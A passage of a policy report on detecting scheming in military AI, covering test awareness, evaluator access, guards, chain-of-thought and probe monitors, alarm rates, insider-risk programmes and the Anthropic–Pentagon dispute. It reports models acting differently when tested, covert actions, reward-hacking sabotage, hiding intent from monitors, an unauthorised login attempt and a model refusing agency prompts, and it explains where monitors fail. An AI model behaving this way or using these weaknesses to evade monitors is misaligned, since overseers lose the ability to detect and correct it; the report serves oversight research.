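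Replaying the work of agents is harder, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. Connecting an untested model to live tools would let it cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools, with access to the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. At first, a model that had to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. With these resources available to the imitator, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance. A better model may still notice more. In OpenAI's later replays, GPT-6 Astra said it suspected a test more often than its predecessor did.

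Like any random sample, replays can also miss rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect them to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replays also require records of past use. The Department of War could replay requests from GenAI.mil on its own networks, which would be a good test for office work, but it has no such records for a future war or for tasks that no model has yet been allowed to do.

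A cheaper method is to rewrite test questions so that they sound like real requests. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a detector of test awareness to guide the rewriting. Deceptive answers fell by about 25% and refusals rose by about 13%, according to the paper's published summary. The models seem to have been more deceptive when a question looked like a test. Test awareness can therefore make a model look worse than it is, and a test team should measure the direction of the effect before correcting for it.

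### Looking inside the model during a test

If testers can't make a test convincing enough, they may be able to find out whether the model has recognised it as a test. Asking the model is a poor method because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, a question such as "Does this look like a test?" suggests that it is one. Testers can instead examine the model's internal activity, but this requires white-box access, since black-box access shows them only the model's inputs and outputs.

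Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for any serious test of deception. One piece of evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's chain of thought. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them into other runs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who relied on the 13.2% figure would have underestimated the rate without those thoughts by almost half, and ordinary customer access does not allow the edits that revealed the difference.

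Reading the chain of thought is not enough either. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo Research makes three recommendations:

- Evaluators should get the raw chain of thought, the internal activity, permission to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards.
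- If a developer can turn down a model's awareness of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do so too.
- Outside evaluators should generally get whatever kinds of access the developer's own evaluators used.

Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from these rules, but the numbers support its main point. However, Apollo goes too far in advising evaluators to assume that test awareness is always present and always affects the results. OpenAI's replays suggest that awareness can be about as rare in a test as in real use, at least for conversations with GPT-5.2.

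Reducing a model's test awareness is also not straightforward. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained on documents saying that it behaved differently in tests, for instance by adding a certain kind of label to its Python code. Researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity, which made it act as though it were in service even during a test. This shows that the method can work when researchers know which difference to expect because they planted it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, Anthropic could not be sure that it was weakening only test awareness.

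Most outside evaluators can't try any of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their access to model internals, training data and developers' own test results as highly limited and dependent on what each developer allows. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing evaluators inside AI companies, with access rights that both sides agree on before the review begins. The company could log what the evaluators do to protect its secrets, but terms that are too strict would stop them from following up a surprising result.

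Some at Apollo now doubt that examining the finished model will be enough. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* (July 2026) argues that outsiders should also study how a developer trained a model, including its earlier versions, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. This could help because a model may show bad behaviour before it learns to hide it. In Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, sabotage appeared at about the time the model learned to cheat, and anyone watching the training could have seen both.

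### Copies of military networks

None of these methods has much to do with the military yet. CNAS notes that there has been little research into whether a military setting makes misbehaviour more likely. It wants the government to support test environments that closely imitate national security systems, much like cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of networks that people can attack without harming the originals. In a copy of the depot, the assistant could have full control of a ledger that looked real, and a false entry would not keep any real vehicle off the road.

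The F-35 fighter shows how difficult it is to build an environment like this. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert recount in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* how the programme needed a simulator for combat scenarios that were too dangerous or expensive to fly. The programme underestimated the work and abandoned its first attempt. The second succeeded and now sets the standard for such simulators, but it was ready only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft, so the problems testers then found were more expensive to fix.

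A copy of a supply network should be easier to build than a simulator of air combat, since much of the network is ordinary software. But the copy has to be more convincing, because pilots fly properly even when they know they are in a simulator, whereas a test meant to catch a scheming model is of little use if the model knows the network is a copy. Schmidt and colleagues add that many of the Pentagon's rapid programmes have no realistic test environment, and that the tools for automating realistic tests are still little more than prototypes.

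### The Pentagon's operational test office

Someone also has to judge whether a test was realistic enough. For major weapons, that is the job of the Pentagon's director of operational testing, whose office Congress created in 1983 after scandals over equipment such as the M16 rifle. In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which ordered staff cuts at the office in May 2025, the Department of Defense argues that some of the office's work slowed the delivery of the best systems to the forces.

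The order left the testing office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Counts of the earlier workforce differ, with Military Times reporting 94 people, including 82 civilians, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reporting 126 civilian posts, 20 of them vacant. The Secretary estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

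The office had other problems besides losing staff. GAO found that the end of a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Tate works, disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and that a reduction in secure workspaces made it harder to oversee classified programmes. In an August letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the testing office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) covered the dispute in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Without those reports, outsiders will find it harder to check whether systems that did well in operational tests also did well in service, which is the best evidence of whether the tests were realistic.

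A year earlier, two former directors of the office, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), had warned about this in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They support automated testing and think AI could help run it, but they argue that cutting human testers before the automated tools are reliable could leave the military with neither. They also expect that reducing testing would slow the adoption of AI, because commanders will hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they don't know. Former heads of an office can be expected to defend it, but other former officials shared the concern about independence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Those officials did accept that the cuts might get weapons to the forces faster.

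The services' own agencies run operational tests, so the cuts leave that testing in place but weaken the outside check on it, especially for programmes on the faster "middle tier" route, few of which are on the office's oversight list. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. A scheming evaluation would need the outside check more than most tests do, since a service that wanted its model approved could choose, perhaps unknowingly, traps that the model was likely to recognise.

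Experts from outside government could fill part of the gap. CNAS suggests giving some of them security clearances in advance, so that agencies can call on them in a crisis, and using government purchases to support independent evaluators. But *Evaluation Awareness*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that those evaluators are short of time as well as access; Apollo, for example, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

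## What does monitoring in service add?

Monitoring in service covers the one situation that testers cannot create, which is real use. If the hoarding depot assistant reports honestly until it sees a delivery that nobody could fake, no test before fielding will expose it. It will falsify the ledger only in service, so someone has to be watching then.

How good a monitor needs to be depends on the harm. Suppose the assistant files one false report a day and the monitor has a 10% chance of catching each. The army will find out after ten days on average, which may be soon enough if the reports are about fuel pumps. If the assistant instead emails a classified inventory to a journalist, the same monitor has a 90% chance of missing it, and the army may not get another chance to stop the leak.

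Monitoring also gives a system less to gain from waiting until after testing to misbehave. In the game-theory examples described earlier, a system that had passed its tests could misbehave without further risk. If every use carries some risk of discovery, a system that schemes in its first month may lose whatever it could have gained later. This works only if the people in charge can shut the system down, so it depends on governability.

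### What defence guidance already provides

The Department of Defense planned for monitoring mainly because systems and their surroundings change. Its manual on operational testing of AI requires the test master plan to include a plan for monitoring changes in design or environment that may call for new tests. Test agencies must make it possible to promptly detect data drift, which occurs when a system's inputs no longer resemble the data it learned from. They must also support controls in the field, such as automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem.

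Two guidebooks from 2025 add runtime assurance, in which a simpler, more trusted component checks a complex one and takes over when necessary. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense describes a machine-learning model working in parallel with a less capable but more dependable alternative. A decision module chooses between them in real time. It might check whether:

- the system is in a state that was rare or unknown in training;
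- the input lies outside the range of the examples used in development;
- the output lies outside the range seen in training;
- a very small change in the input would change the output.

For example, if a drone's learned landing software meets a crosswind stronger than any in its training, the software could hand over to a conventional autopilot. Testers must then also check that the software detects the problem and switches in time, and that the autopilot can land the drone safely. If a person takes over instead, testers must also consider attention, fatigue and response time.

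The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes runtime assurance as a "wrapper" that follows fixed rules and can force the system into a fail-safe condition. Testers can then try more dangerous manoeuvres without risking a catastrophe. The department concedes that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. It also recommends "cognitive instrumentation", recording a system's internal state and decisions so that testers can see why it acted as it did, but warns that the data may overwhelm them and may still not explain an AI component.

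Most of these measures would do little to expose the hoarding assistant:

| Measure | Main purpose | Would it expose the hoarding? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | Spot changes that call for new tests | No, if nothing has changed |
| Drift detection | Spot unfamiliar inputs | No, since the deliveries are ordinary |
| Automatic alerts and disengagement | Respond to poor performance | Only if a false report crosses a set limit |
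| Return to an earlier version | Recover from a fault | No, but it may help once someone has found the hoarding |
| Runtime assurance | Handle unfamiliar conditions and enforce known limits | Only if it can check reports against an independent count |
| Cognitive instrumentation | Find the causes of bad decisions | Possibly, if the records show why it withheld the pumps |

A report of 40 pumps is an ordinary output from ordinary inputs, so it would pass all four of the decision module's checks.

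It is also unclear whether any of this guidance applies to the assistant. The manual excludes generative AI, and the guidebook on autonomous systems excludes business systems and decision aids that do not act physically, so a language model that keeps a ledger falls outside both.

### Guards that do not trust the AI

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI argue for trusting the AI component as little as possible. They start from the limits of testing. Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. Showing the aviation rate by testing alone would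 therefore take around a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years.

Engineers can certify aircraft because they also understand how the systems work. If their analysis makes them highly confident that a design has no dangerous faults, n hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. They can also build the evidence in stages. If a new fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing may be enough to begin service, and the first year's record then helps to justify a second year of flying.

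This reasoning depends on that initial confidence in the design, which nobody has for a model with billions of learned parameters. The reasoning is especially weak for a system that might be scheming, since a first year without problems may only mean that the system has not yet had the right opportunity to misbehave.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want safety to rest on guards, components simple enough for engineers to understand almost completely. For example, an AI might fly an unmanned aircraft while a conventional navigation system checks that it stays inside an approved block of airspace. If the aircraft leaves, a conventional guidance system takes over. Engineers then have to prove that the guard works, and they can do so while assuming very little about the AI.

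Such a guard would be useful against scheming because it turns the aircraft back whether a faulty sensor or a hidden goal sent it off course. But the AI must have no way to alter the guard. This matters for any safety system, and it matters more here because a scheming AI might look for a way to alter it.

The approach becomes weaker when the guard has to interpret its surroundings. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software could have made the same mistake.

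General-purpose models are harder still to guard, because whether an output is harmful depends on its use. A guard that checks a rewritten essay, for instance, may be unable to distinguish help for a non-native speaker from help for a plagiarist. At the depot, a simple program could check a report of "40 pumps available" against a hand count and block all email to outside addresses, but it could not detect a subtly misleading summary of a maintenance report.

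Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that guards with general rules cannot provide assurance for such models. They recommend that developers let customers add guards for particular applications, which fits the idea of judging reliability separately for each use. A second AI model could also act as a guard, but some cases are hard for both models, and there is no practical way to show that their failures are unrelated. If they were unrelated, two models that each failed once in 10,000 uses would fail together only once in 100 million.

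### Reading a model's reasoning and internal activity

When no simple rule can define a bad output, a monitor can check how the model produced the output. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a language model could read other models' chains of thought and catch them exploiting loopholes. At the depot, such a monitor might detect the assistant's plan to hide 20 pumps, and do so before the false figure reached anyone.

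OpenAI also found that penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and made the models hide their intent. CNAS warned that government penalties could have the same effect.

Keeping the monitor's findings out of the training reward helps, but may not be enough. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model, discards those that the monitor flags and releases one of the others, the developer may have selected the version whose scheming is hardest to detect.

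Monitors can also read a model's internal activity, which may reveal information the model never writes down. The usual tool is an activation probe, a small classifier that looks for patterns in the numbers a model computes as it works. The detector Anthropic built for its sleeper agents was an early example. Probes need little extra computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway.

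*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research review on LessWrong, describes probes as a practical part of the safeguards that leading developers already use. The two systems it discusses monitor for misuse, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack, and do not address the possibility that a model could learn in training to evade the probe. In tests by Google DeepMind, one of the developers, known tricks for getting round safeguards still worked against every method more than 1% of the time.

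Anthropic is training Claude to translate internal activity into ordinary text to make it easier to read. In another study, Anthropic found an internal "workspace" that holds thoughts that don't appear in the model's output. Anthropic writes that its techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning.

Translations are difficult to check. If a probe flags an unauthorised login, an investigator can look in the server's records. But if a translation indicates that the model intends to hide something, and the model has not yet acted, there is no separate record of its intention to compare the translation with.

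### Ten thousand alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose that AI agents on a military network take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises

0.90 × 100 = 90 real alarms, and

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms.

Out of 10,089 alarms, only 90 are real. That is 0.9%, or fewer than 1 in 100.

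The watch officer would therefore have to respond to an alarm about every nine seconds. If each takes two minutes to check, the day's alarms need 336 hours of work, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. One officer could check 240 alarms in a shift and, picking them at random, would find about two of the 100 harmful actions.

An officer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time, so it is tempting to stop reading them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that human supervisors typically either ignore automation or trust it completely, which is a well-known problem. They also cite AI intelligence systems that can propose 100 targets a day, when people had found about 50 a year. People still have to approve each target, but it is difficult to review so many properly.

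A flagged action is still about 90 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, so it would make sense to delay it briefly for another automatic check. The delay might hardly matter for a parts order, but it could be unacceptable for an air-defence battery under attack.

For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000, instead of one in 100. Another option is to have further monitors review the alarms. The table shows what would happen if each had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes:

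| Monitors in sequence | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 3 | 73 | 1 | 99% |

An officer could easily read 74 alarms a day, but would never see 27 of the 100 harmful actions. It is also optimistic to assume that the monitors' mistakes are unrelated. If a model gives an innocent explanation for a false report, that explanation might cause all three monitors to miss it.

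### How OpenAI monitors and halts its models

OpenAI uses a sequence of this kind to monitor models in its own research and internal work. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the first layer consists of activation probes, which check every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model generates and pass possible problems to slower, more expensive layers. Those layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response.

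OpenAI described an earlier version of this system in August, after the Hugging Face breach. Before then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training and evaluation run in which models used tools. The new system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

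OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule gives staff a default when the evidence is unclear, although it would be disruptive if most alarms were false.

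OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system announced in November 2026, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop the job. It covers every research job in which a model generates output, and it stops the output if Control Room itself fails. But if an alert and a review each took the full 30 minutes, the model would have an hour before anyone ordered a halt. Emailing a secret takes seconds, so such acts need a check that can block them before they happen.

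OpenAI uses automatic stops for at least one clear limit. Its November risk report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides the safeguards into three stages: research, internal use and release to outside customers. During research, models train without internet access. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. This resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's fenced aircraft, since a monitor can detect a forbidden connection without working out the model's goals.

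There is some evidence that the monitoring works. In July, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one miss, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing environments. On a classified network, the same act could be a serious security breach. Because OpenAI already knew about these situations, the replays do not show how often the monitoring would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

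Developers also test their safeguards against models that act as a hostile one might.

### Treating models as insider risks

Defence agencies already have programmes for monitoring people cleared to access secrets. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, proposes extending these programmes to AI models. It defines an insider risk as someone with authorised access to information, networks or other important resources taking actions that can damage national security.

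The US definition covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". An agency could therefore treat both the depot assistant that hides pumps and the one that misreads labels as risks, without deciding whether software can have intentions. AI models do have an insider's access. Pistillo and colleagues report that they now run on the Department of War's classified networks, and that GenAI.mil has passed 1.3 million users.

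Most existing policies define an insider as a person or as "personnel", so they may not cover a model. To close the gap, Pistillo and colleagues recommend at least three measures:

1. Agencies should test models adversarially in the settings where they will work.
2. They should monitor models continuously, report attempts at misaligned actions and block them promptly.
3. They should add controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring.

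Pistillo and colleagues want reliability to be a "continuously validated operational condition", which officials would keep checking after they buy or field a model. Precedents include continuous vetting of people with security clearances and monitoring of users on classified networks. Agencies would also decide in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and how to contain such a model, revoke its permissions and review the case.

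The proposal has the practical advantage of using existing offices and procedures, but those procedures do not always work. Pistillo and colleagues cite Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who hid his spying for decades. They also acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in adversarial experiments will not necessarily misbehave in service.

Calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people goes too far. Models are easier to investigate in some ways, because an agency can record everything a model reads and writes and can rerun a suspicious episode thousands of times. It can do neither with an officer. But a model may take far more actions than any employee, so an insider-risk office would face many more false alarms.

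Removing a model's access can also be more disruptive than removing a person's. An agency can suspend an officer who leaks documents while colleagues carry on, but if a model leaks them, every copy of that version is suspect, and the agency may have to stop them all at once. Going back to the previous version helps only if that version does not have the same fault. Units therefore need a way to keep working while the model is switched off.

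## What do defence rules and contracts require?

No published US defence rule appears to require anyone to test a language model for scheming before the armed forces use it, or to watch for scheming afterwards. Congress and the White House have told officials to write standards for testing advanced AI, but have mostly let them decide what the standards cover. Until officials write those standards, the people who write each contract and test plan mainly decide whether anyone looks for scheming.

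### The gap in the AI testing manual

Such a rule would naturally belong in the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, which took effect in December 2024. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures were most mature there. It therefore covers software that identifies vehicles in drone footage, but not generative AI or reinforcement learning, which developers of modern language models usually combine.

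The department said it would update the manual when procedures for these kinds of AI mature, but it gave no date and did not define "mature". In July 2026, the Department of War's list of manuals still showed no change. The plan is also slightly circular, because procedures mature through use, and the manual gives test teams no reason to use them on language models.

Programmes that buy language models still come under the department's general instruction on operational testing and its manuals on testing software and on cyber testing during development. A model built into an autonomous weapon would also come under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires realistic testing. But it can be hard to say which systems that policy covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that people cannot agree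 on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Under these rules, testers at the depot would check whether the assistant's stock figures are right and whether an outsider could break into it, but they would not specifically be led to check whether it reports differently when it expects an audit. The rules are also written for acquisition programmes. A unit that starts using a chatbot on GenAI.mil to track its parts is not running an acquisition programme, so it may have no test plan.

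Some checks happen anyway. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit by Anthropic against the department, describes several. A defence security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Officials separately approved Anthropic's model Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified information. Before each new model went into use, the department and its cloud providers tested the model's security, gave it prompts resembling real tasks, and compared its answers with people's.

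The clearance and the cloud approval mostly concern security. Only the trial prompts show how the model behaves. They would probably expose an incompetent model, but one that could recognise a test might pass them easily.

### Standards that officials still have to write

Under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, defence, intelligence and standards officials were to refine the department's frameworks for responsible AI and issue an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies, according to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The plan set no deadline for either task. Fifteen months later, GAO described the department as still implementing its 2020 principles for responsible AI.

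Congress was more specific in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Three sections bear most directly on reliability:

- Section 1533 requires a team led by the department's chief AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses, and guidelines for assessing future ones.
- Section 1535 creates a steering committee to plan for much more advanced AI, including how commanders could override it.
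- Section 6603 tells the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, including ways to assess trustworthiness.

Apollo Research says sections 1535 and 6603 reflect reliability and governability, two principles from earlier defence and intelligence policies on AI. That is a fair reading of their purpose, but none of the wording Apollo quotes from the three sections requires a test for scheming. The team could probably satisfy section 1533 with a framework that scores models only on accuracy and security. Section 224 of the act allows the department to set up new research institutes, and Apollo hopes these will build realistic honeypots for defence settings.

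In June 2026, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. A scheming model pursues other objectives, so it would make sense to look for scheming when testing steerability.

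The memorandum also orders standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days. Officials may classify the methods and have to publish them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn whether they cover scheming. In its advice to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's requirements to become contract terms. That would extend them to suppliers, since the memorandum itself binds only agencies and gives nobody outside government a right to enforce it.

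Three days earlier, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which deals with a different danger. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence.

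The order does not mention reliability or misalignment. A benchmark of hacking skill would presumably have rated Claude Mythos 5 highly, but it would not have shown that the model would attack people outside its exercise. Thirty days is ten times as long as Apollo had to test GPT-6 Astra, so government evaluators could use the time to look for scheming, although the order does not call for this.

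These measures, together with the January strategy, set the following deadlines:

| Deadline | What is due | Bearing on scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Steering committee on future AI (section 1535) | Could recommend tests and ways to override a model |
| 1 June 2026 | Model assessment team (section 1533) | None until the team writes its framework |
| 8 July 2026 | "Any lawful use" wording in AI contracts (January strategy) | None; it limits what suppliers can forbid |
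| 1 August 2026 | Benchmark of hacking ability (Executive Order 14409) | Measures capacity but not propensity |
| 3 September 2026 | Update of Directive 3000.09 (NSPM-11) | Could tighten testing, but only for weapons |
| 3 October 2026 | Standard test methods (NSPM-11) | Could include scheming tests |
| 31 January 2027 | Steering committee's report to Congress | Could recommend new rules |
| 1 June 2027 | Assessment framework (section 1533) | Could make scheming tests standard across the department |

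The last item may matter most to suppliers. The department has until mid-2027 to produce it, and officials will have fielded many new models by then if they keep to the January strategy's 30-day pace.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's rules have a wider scope. The Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, binds the ministry's staff and covers AI in general, so it would apply to a British depot's assistant even if that assistant were a language model. The directive requires teams to assess and manage a system's risks throughout its life, and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry.

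But the directive sets no test for scheming. It leaves each team to work out which risks its system poses and what evidence it needs. A team that had never heard of scheming could follow the directive carefully and still not look for it.

NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, impose weaker obligations because they are political commitments, and a government that tests too little faces no penalty under them. The principles on reliability and governability closely follow the American ones. They give the allies a common vocabulary, but a British officer who receives a stock report from an American AI system cannot infer from them that anyone has tested the system for scheming.

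### The case for speed

The US government is adopting military AI before its test standards are ready because its January strategy ranks the danger of moving too slowly above that of imperfect alignment. The White House argues in NSPM-11 that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded their own military AI with little regard for human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

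This argument has some merit. No developer can show that its model is perfectly aligned, so a department that waited for perfection would never field a model. Delay also does harm, which people can forget because accident reports don't record it.

Whether testing is worth the delay depends on the use, as some invented figures for the depot show. Suppose the assistant would save 1,000 hours of staff time a day, so a 30-day delay for testing would cost 30,000 hours. Testers think there is a 2% chance that it is scheming, and their tests would expose half of all schemers. If undetected scheming would do damage worth D hours of work, testing saves on average

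0.02 × 0.5 × D = 0.01D hours.

The delay is therefore worthwhile only if D exceeds 3 million hours, or roughly a year's work for 1,500 people. Missing fuel pumps would probably do much less damage than that, so the strategy's ranking looks right for this depot. An agent that leaked war plans or attacked an ally's network could easily do more, so a single ranking for the whole department is too crude to settle both cases.

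Better tests would also help people who want speed. By the same calculation, if the tests took three days instead of 30, they would be worth running whenever the possible damage exceeded 300,000 hours.

### Who decides when a model is ready?

In autumn 2025, the department and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

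Anthropic's argument was partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be an undesirable act under Tate's definition.

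Anthropic also objected that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Better test results could address the worry about mistakes, but not these objections.

The department objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold "veto power" over the department. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he did not say its models were unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

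The two sides were arguing about two jobs that are easier to keep separate, supplying evidence about a model and deciding on its use. A developer knows how it trained a model and where the model tends to fail, while the department knows the mission and the alternatives, and its officials answer for the result. It therefore makes sense for the developer to supply the evidence and for officials to decide, as they do with other equipment. Amodei conceded much of this when he said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

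But a developer's warning that its model is not ready for a use is also evidence, and an official should have to respond to it before authorising that use. An "any lawful use" clause does not prevent a developer from giving such a warning, but the threat of exclusion may prevent it. The next company to find a serious weakness in its model could reasonably fear that reporting it would look like another attempt at a veto.

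The court record also includes a real case of open refusal, which is easier to deal with than scheming. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The model did not do what the agency needed, but staff could see the problem, and Anthropic worked with them to fix it.

### Can the department verify what it buys?

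The department itself has said bluntly that it cannot verify a supplier's model. In March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a memorandum to justify excluding Anthropic. He argued that the department would have "to operate a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

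The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for these fears. Undisputed testimony showed that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and that Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the department asks it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic. On 27 August, the judge ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

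The judge also observed that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss hidden biases. Research on scheming suggests why they might, since the sleeper agents kept their hidden behaviour through safety training and several recent models can often tell when they are being tested. But this problem applies to every supplier of advanced models, so it supports testing all of them more thoroughly, as Apollo wants, rather than excluding one.

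Tate wrote his paper to counter this kind of confusion about trust. The department distrusted Anthropic's executives, but a test team needs to know whether it can trust the model. A friendly supplier can deliver a scheming model without realising it.

Keeping suppliers out of deployed systems also limits their ability to detect misbehaviour. The version of Claude built for national security users has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. This prevents Anthropic from sabotaging the model remotely, but also from noticing if it misbehaves. Anthropic found the four intrusions during its own tests by searching its transcripts. On a classified network, only the government could run such a search. NSPM-11 makes this separation general policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they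 depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies that follow it will have to do most of the monitoring themselves.

Anthropic lost a parallel case brought under a different procurement law. At a hearing in May, one appeal judge called the model "still unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court decided that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology.

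On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion stands under the law at issue in the appeal, even though Anthropic won in California under the other law.

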